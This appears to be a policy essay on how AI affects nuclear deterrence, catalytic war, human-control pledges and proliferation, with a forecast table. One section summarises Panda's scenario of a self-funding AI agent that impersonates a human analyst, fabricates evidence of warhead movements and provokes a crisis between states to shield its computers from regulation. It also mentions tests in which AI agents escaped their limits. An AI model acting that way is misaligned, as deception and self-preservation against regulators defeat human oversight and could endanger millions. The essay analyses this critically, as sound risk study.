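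Mobile launchers have been hard to destroy. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew many missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but a US Air Force survey after the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. The technology was much better by 2026. In the war with Iran, American drones circled to look for hidden missiles and drones, while Iranian crews tried to fire before they were found. AI helped both sides find targets, according to AI Frontiers, yet the contest went on for months. An attacker can tolerate some surviving launchers if the missiles carry conventional warheads, but a few nuclear missiles could destroy several cities.

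Submarines are harder still to find. Water blocks most light and radio waves, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and a quiet submarine is hard to detect in a large area of ocean. The ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* discusses whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide. AI might pick out faint signals that people miss, but only if sensors record them. For now, Russia's good submarine force protects it from a disarming strike much better than North Korea's small fleet protects Kim.

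The fear might lead governments to loosen control of their weapons more often than to use them early. Firing first would not save Kim, since he cannot destroy the American forces that would retaliate. It could still make sense to him if he were certain that an attack was imminent and that he would not survive it. Without that certainty, he has reasons to disperse his weapons, automate retaliation or build more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that their forces can survive a first strike.

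North Korea seems to be building more nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that it has 60 to 100 and can produce enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. At that rate, it could add 35 to 90 in five years. A larger arsenal would be harder to destroy and might make Kim less nervous, but his officers would have more weapons to guard.

### Provoking a war between others

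A third party can also push two nuclear states towards war. Strategists call this catalytic nuclear war, and they have usually imagined a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group doing it to gain some advantage. In 2008, after militants attacked Mumbai, a hoax phone call came close to causing a military confrontation. The caller posed as India's foreign minister and threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller did not need AI, but software that copies a person's voice would make such a hoax more convincing.

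Fake images can also reach leaders directly. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. A fake image is unlikely to start a war on its own, because intelligence agencies can check whether an attack has happened. It is more dangerous when an attack seems plausible and there is little time to check, or when a ruler has frightened away the people who would tell him the image is fake.

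In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) asks whether the third party could be an AI agent that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing without human help. Such an agent would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's computers. It would not need to break into a nuclear command system or want to start a war.

In one of Panda's examples, the agent poses online as a human analyst of a country's missile forces. It builds a strong record, and journalists and a rival's intelligence service come to rely on it. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival concludes that it would have less warning of an attack and raises its readiness. Panda acknowledges that this assumes the rival is not using equally capable AI to check the evidence.

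An agent might do this to protect itself. Panda imagines two nuclear states trying to regulate advanced AI and the computers it runs on. If their rules threatened the agent's computers, it might provoke a crisis between them to distract both governments. The agent could attack one state's networks and make the other look responsible, or pay local militants to start fighting on a disputed border. Even if investigators discovered the agent, one government might suspect that its rival controlled it.

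Panda's scenario depends on an agent that can support itself for a long time, hide from both governments, and deceive experienced analysts. Panda thinks agents may soon be able to do the first, and cites recent tests in which AI agents escaped the limits set for them, but escaping a test is much easier than provoking a war. A government or militant group using AI to deceive others is a more immediate danger. Hotlines and agreed ways of confirming messages would help against both human and AI deception, if the rivals were willing to use them during a crisis.

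### Human-control pledges and fail-safe reviews

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control, but Russia has not. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea appear to have made no commitment as explicit. Russia may still have Perimeter, and North Korea's law promises an automatic strike.

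AI Frontiers suggests that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered giving up the decision. Their statement covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that warn a leader of an attack or suggest how to respond. Even Perimeter might have complied with it, since an official in the bunker had the final say. Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, partly because the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or held sustained talks on how to put it into practice.

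A promise about software would be harder for inspectors to check than the number of missiles. A government would have to show its rivals the code that helps control its nuclear weapons, and could change that code after they left. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. They still favour a binding treaty, because a government would face worse consequences for breaking a formal promise than for ignoring an informal one, and they want each member to write the ban into domestic law. The United States has already passed a law calling for a human role in nuclear decisions. Such laws would be a weaker constraint in a country where the ruler can change them at will.

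Kimball suggests that the nuclear states also discuss technical barriers to prevent AI from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. He wants their armed forces to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow good practice. He also urges the governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, whether or not AI had caused it. A ruler with a small and vulnerable force would find this change hardest to accept, because he fears losing his weapons if he waits.

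Governments could also carry out fail-safe reviews, searching their own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, a false warning, a cyberattack or a disloyal insider could lead to nuclear use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in a defence law passed in December 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged other nuclear states to do the same. A government can fix the faults it finds without revealing them to its rivals or relying on their promises.

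A review of AI could include exercises that feed a warning system false evidence of an attack to see whether the officers on duty question it. Reviewers could also check what an automated system does when its communications fail, and whether a human can stop it in time. These tests would be least useful in countries like North Korea, where admitting a mistake can be dangerous.

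## Whether AI gives governments more reason to seek the bomb

AI might change how many governments want nuclear weapons, by changing what they fear and what else they can rely on for protection. A fail-safe review can make an existing arsenal safer, but it doesn't affect how many other governments want one. Allison and Herzog assumed in their model that more governments would try to get a bomb if AI made a secret programme easier to hide, but concealment matters only to a government that already wants one.

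### Why governments have wanted the bomb

The usual explanation is that states build nuclear weapons when they face a military threat they cannot meet in another way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, accepts that this explains the largest number of cases. The Soviet Union reacted to the American bomb, India to China's and Pakistan to India's. But he thinks two other motives explain some cases better. One is domestic politics, when scientists, officers or politicians push for a programme that benefits them. The other is what having the weapons, or giving them up, symbolises about a country's place in the world.

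France is Sagan's main example of a country that wanted the bomb for prestige. Charles de Gaulle seemed confident during the crises of 1958 and 1962 that the Soviet Union would not attack NATO in Europe. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. In Ukraine, support for keeping the Soviet weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, yet the country gave them up. Sagan partly credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because of the treaty, a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have looked more like Iraq or North Korea than like France. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to jointly threaten economic penalties.

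A later comparison of cases, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both.

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) also treat security as the main motive for seeking the bomb, and ask why so few threatened countries have it. They argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if the bomb's security benefit would outweigh the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity if its enemies would lose too much by attacking before the bomb is ready. A weak army makes a country more willing but also easier to attack, so weak states without allies rarely succeed. A fully reliable ally removes the wish for a bomb, while a less reliable one may deter attackers but leave the wish in place.

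This theory largely leaves out what kind of government is deciding. Way and Weeks found that personalist rulers start programmes more often, perhaps because they treat threats to themselves as threats to the country.

### An equaliser against AI-equipped forces

A government that cannot match an enemy's AI-equipped forces may want nuclear weapons so that it doesn't have to. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, describes how such forces can combine AI with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space to track and destroy targets that used to survive by moving, including missiles, ships and groups of leaders. He also thinks nuclear weapons have returned to strategic competition, among smaller countries as well as the superpowers.

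The idea that nuclear weapons can offset a conventional threat is older than AI. Sagan suggests that Israel, and possibly Pakistan, sought them for this reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Indian general Krishnaswamy Sundarji reportedly drew the lesson that a country should never fight the United States without nuclear weapons.

Iran comes closest to a current official case. Mohsen Rezaei, who runs its national security council, said on state television that the leadership was debating whether to keep its pre-war nuclear doctrine and had made no new decision, according to Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026). Prominent members of parliament have argued that enemies would not dare attack a nuclear-armed Iran or target its leaders. AI helped find targets in that war, but the politicians' argument would be just as strong if human analysts had chosen all the targets.

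Debs and Monteiro's theory points to a serious objection, which is that if AI makes a weak state feel exposed, it probably also makes that state's nuclear sites easier to find and destroy. AI could therefore lead to more attempts to build the bomb and more preventive wars without adding many nuclear states. The governments best able to pursue the bomb in response would be those with strong armies or protective allies, and few of those are unstable.

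The fear may also grow slowly. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the speed at which armed forces can absorb AI matters most, and that they absorb it slowly. A weaker country might therefore have years to adapt before deciding that it needs a nuclear weapon.

### Insurance against a rival's lead in AI

A government might also fear what a rival's AI could do later. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then build enough hardware, quickly enough, to have a realistic chance of destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike, and weaker countries would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

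A country without nuclear weapons might conclude it should get them before a rival becomes strong enough to stop it. But if the prediction is right, small arsenals would be among the first to lose their value. A ten-year programme begun today would also finish at about the time the rival's lead appeared.

A small nuclear arsenal could be poor insurance against a rival's lead in AI. To take invented numbers, suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance that the arsenal would still deter the rival if it did. The arsenal would then help in only 10 percent of cases. If trying to build it brought a 15 percent chance of a preventive attack, and the government considered such an attack as bad as facing a dominant rival it could not deter, it would be safer without the programme.

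No government without nuclear weapons appears to have publicly given a rival's lead in AI as a reason to want them. Governments have easier ways to respond to such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. Iran has already threatened data centres in the Gulf and could hit them without a nuclear weapon.

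### Electricity for data centres

AI also uses a lot of electricity, which has revived interest in nuclear power. In CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, the lawyer David D'Amato calls the AI boom the "perfect cover" for a weapons programme. A government could say it was only competing in AI while it built plants for enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. D'Amato does not name a government that is doing this. The demand for power is real, however, and the US Department of Energy hopes AI can at least double the speed of reactor projects and more than halve operating costs.

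A country can run reactors without enriching uranium. South Korea has more than twenty and buys enrichment abroad. The United Arab Emirates built four after promising not to enrich. Buying fuel is usually cheaper than building an enrichment plant for a few reactors. A company that needs electricity for a data centre soon can get it faster from gas or solar power than from a new reactor. Governments have also never needed AI as an excuse to enrich uranium. Iran has said for more than twenty years that its enrichment is for peaceful purposes.

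Data centres' demand for electricity could still bring a country closer to the bomb without anyone planning it. Following Sagan's argument about domestic politics, a larger nuclear industry would employ more people with an interest in expanding it, and some of them may lobby for enrichment on grounds of cost or national pride. If they succeeded, a later ruler would inherit the enrichment plants. Levite and Dalton argue in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) that the threshold, the point just short of having a weapon, is increasingly important to proliferation strategy. Demand for electricity is more likely to increase the number of countries near that threshold than the number trying to cross it.

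### How AI could reduce demand

A weak country would have less need of a bomb if AI improved its conventional defences. Pakistan's prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it were satisfied with its conventional arms. Bhutto had already started such a programme, so he may have been bargaining for weapons, but his reasoning is the same as Debs and Monteiro's. Ukraine has used cheap drones, some with AI guidance, to help hold off a much larger army. It is unclear whether AI will favour defenders in general, since attackers can use the same tools. A country with stronger defences would also be harder to stop from building a bomb if it still wanted one.

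AI could also discourage governments from seeking the bomb by making their programmes more likely to be discovered. Debs and Monteiro wrote in 2016 that no state facing a credible threat of preventive attack had ever hidden a programme until the bomb was ready. If governments believe that, with AI, such programmes will still be discovered in time, some will not start one. This effect depends on AI helping inspectors and spies more than the people hiding a programme, which is far from certain.

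A ruler who wants prestige might find it in AI instead of the bomb. Sagan suggested offering countries other routes to status, such as permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India if they stayed non-nuclear. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are now spending heavily on data centres, which are easier to show off than a secret weapons site. Both countries also depend on American chips and could lose access to them if caught building a bomb.

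### The lessons of Iran and North Korea

The best-documented reasons for new interest in the bomb have little to do with AI. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, in two wars, while no one has attacked nuclear-armed North Korea. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, a former Iranian defence minister, said he would support building a bomb if he could go back to the 1990s. Press TV, a state broadcaster, reports that once-marginal calls to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty are now prominent in Iran's national media, though the government may find it useful to publicise such calls as a warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* argues that repeated strikes may delay Iran's programme but leave its rulers more determined to build a bomb in secret.

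North Korea drew a similar lesson from Libya. When NATO aircraft attacked Qaddafi's forces in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that persuading Libya to disarm had been a way of preparing to invade it.

These comparisons leave out how hard North Korea was to attack before it had a bomb. The United States came close to war with North Korea over its nuclear programme in 1994, but the North could hit Seoul with artillery and had a defence treaty with China. Iran had no comparable protection. A government that copied North Korea's programme without similar artillery or a similar ally might be attacked as Iran was.

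Iran's government has also survived without a bomb. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, points out that the structure of government held even though American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. That might reassure officials who care about the state, but it would be less reassuring to a personalist ruler, because the supreme leader was killed.

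### Allies, enrichment and treaties

Doubts about American protection matter most in countries that could build a bomb fairly quickly. South Korea has long wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Its current nuclear agreement with the United States created a commission to consider this, but Washington opposed using the commission for a decade. Just Security, an American law and policy website, reports that President Trump has now approved the idea. Either technology would let Seoul obtain fissile material faster, although President Lee Jae-myung has said he opposes nuclear weapons. In Europe, President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence" to protect other European states. That could reduce the demand for a bomb in Germany or Poland if they trust France more than they now trust the United States.

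Saudi Arabia is a more worrying case, because power there is concentrated in one man, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear agreement that, unlike the American agreement with the UAE, allows enrichment and reprocessing (The Straits Times, *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal*, 2026). Washington was pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium at the same time (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

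According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium only if a two-year joint study finds that doing so would make commercial sense. The agreement relies on bilateral safeguards instead of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. These extra checks would cover only sites built under the agreement, not other future Saudi plants. AGSI expects the agreement to take effect in December 2026, though the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it hard to carry out. Saudi Arabia asked for enrichment long before the current rush to build data centres, so AI cannot be the original reason for the request.

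The treaties that limit nuclear weapons are also weaker. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House reports that in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document, even after its president had cut the draft down to the most basic principles. If Sagan is right about norms, such failures matter because they weaken the bargain behind the treaty. They alone are unlikely to make a government start a weapons programme, but they could make it easier for one to escape punishment if other countries become less willing to impose sanctions on behalf of a treaty they consider unfair.

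### How many new nuclear states forecasters expect

In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and forecasting specialists from 72 countries. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 85 percent expected at least one new country or territory to get nuclear weapons within ten years. They give the figures for each country as shares of that 85 percent. The next table converts them to shares of everyone surveyed and compares them with forecasts by 76 users of the prediction website Metaculus, as they stood in January 2025 in *Will these countries get a nuclear weapon before 2035?*

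| Country or territory | Share of those surveyed who expect it to get nuclear weapons by 2036 | Chance before 2035, according to Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 56% | 70% |
| Saudi Arabia | 45% | 20% |
| South Korea | 40% | 6% |
| Japan | 31% | – |
| Turkey | about 26% | 1% |
| Germany | 20% | 1% |
| Poland | 13% | 1% |
| Taiwan | 9% | – |

The columns measure different things, since 40 percent of people can expect a South Korean bomb without the chance of one being 40 percent. The gap is still large: the people surveyed named an average of about 2.4 of these eight places, while the Metaculus forecasts, including small chances for Ukraine and Finland, add up to about one new nuclear state. Five of the eight are established democracies, so even the higher number would not mean an equal rise in the number of unstable regimes with nuclear weapons.

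As of June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of at least ten nuclear-armed states by 2035 at 80 percent (63 forecasters) and the chance of a new nuclear-armed state by 2030 at 55 percent (139 forecasters). On a separate question, forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that there would still be exactly nine in 2030, so the two 2030 forecasts are slightly inconsistent.

The survey took place before the 2026 war with Iran. About half the respondents were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Most also expected AI to match human abilities on any task by 2036, but that does not mean they thought AI would cause proliferation. Only 22 percent expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon within the decade, down from 48 percent a year earlier.

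Experts seem to have some skill at predicting nuclear proliferation, although Kennedy's 1963 warning is a reason to distrust such predictions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had predicted proliferation better than generalists.

### Guarantees, fuel and limits on enrichment

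Alliance guarantees act most directly on the fear of attack. They have probably done more than anything else to keep Japan, South Korea and Germany non-nuclear. However, Sagan warns that promising to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf makes it harder to argue that nobody should want them. The governments of most concern are also the least able to get a guarantee. The United States will not defend Iran, and a democracy may hesitate to promise to fight for a dictator. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan in September 2025, but Pakistan's defence minister gave conflicting signals about whether it covered nuclear weapons.

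Fuel-supply deals address the economic argument for enrichment. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supplies fail, and Russia provides fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and has agreed to take it back after use. A government that only wants electricity for data centres has little reason to refuse a reliable supply, so one that insists on its own enrichment plant probably wants something else as well, perhaps prestige or a shorter route to a bomb. A supply deal cannot satisfy a government that wants enrichment for its security, and Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the Russian fuel.

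Limits on enrichment reduce a government's opportunity to build a bomb more than its desire for one, but they can also reassure a rival that would otherwise copy its neighbour. An exception for one country can likewise lead others to seek the same. The UAE's agreement with Washington entitles it to terms as favourable as those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East, so it could ask to reopen its promise not to enrich if Saudi Arabia gets permission to do so. The United States could sell advanced AI chips only to countries that accept the Additional Protocol, which would give governments that want data centres a reason to accept closer nuclear inspection.

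A ruler who fears that a foreign power will overthrow him may want a promise that it won't, but such a promise is hard to make believable. In September 2005 the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon just over a year later. Iran's leaders would have even more reason to doubt such a promise, because the second war began while they were negotiating with Washington.
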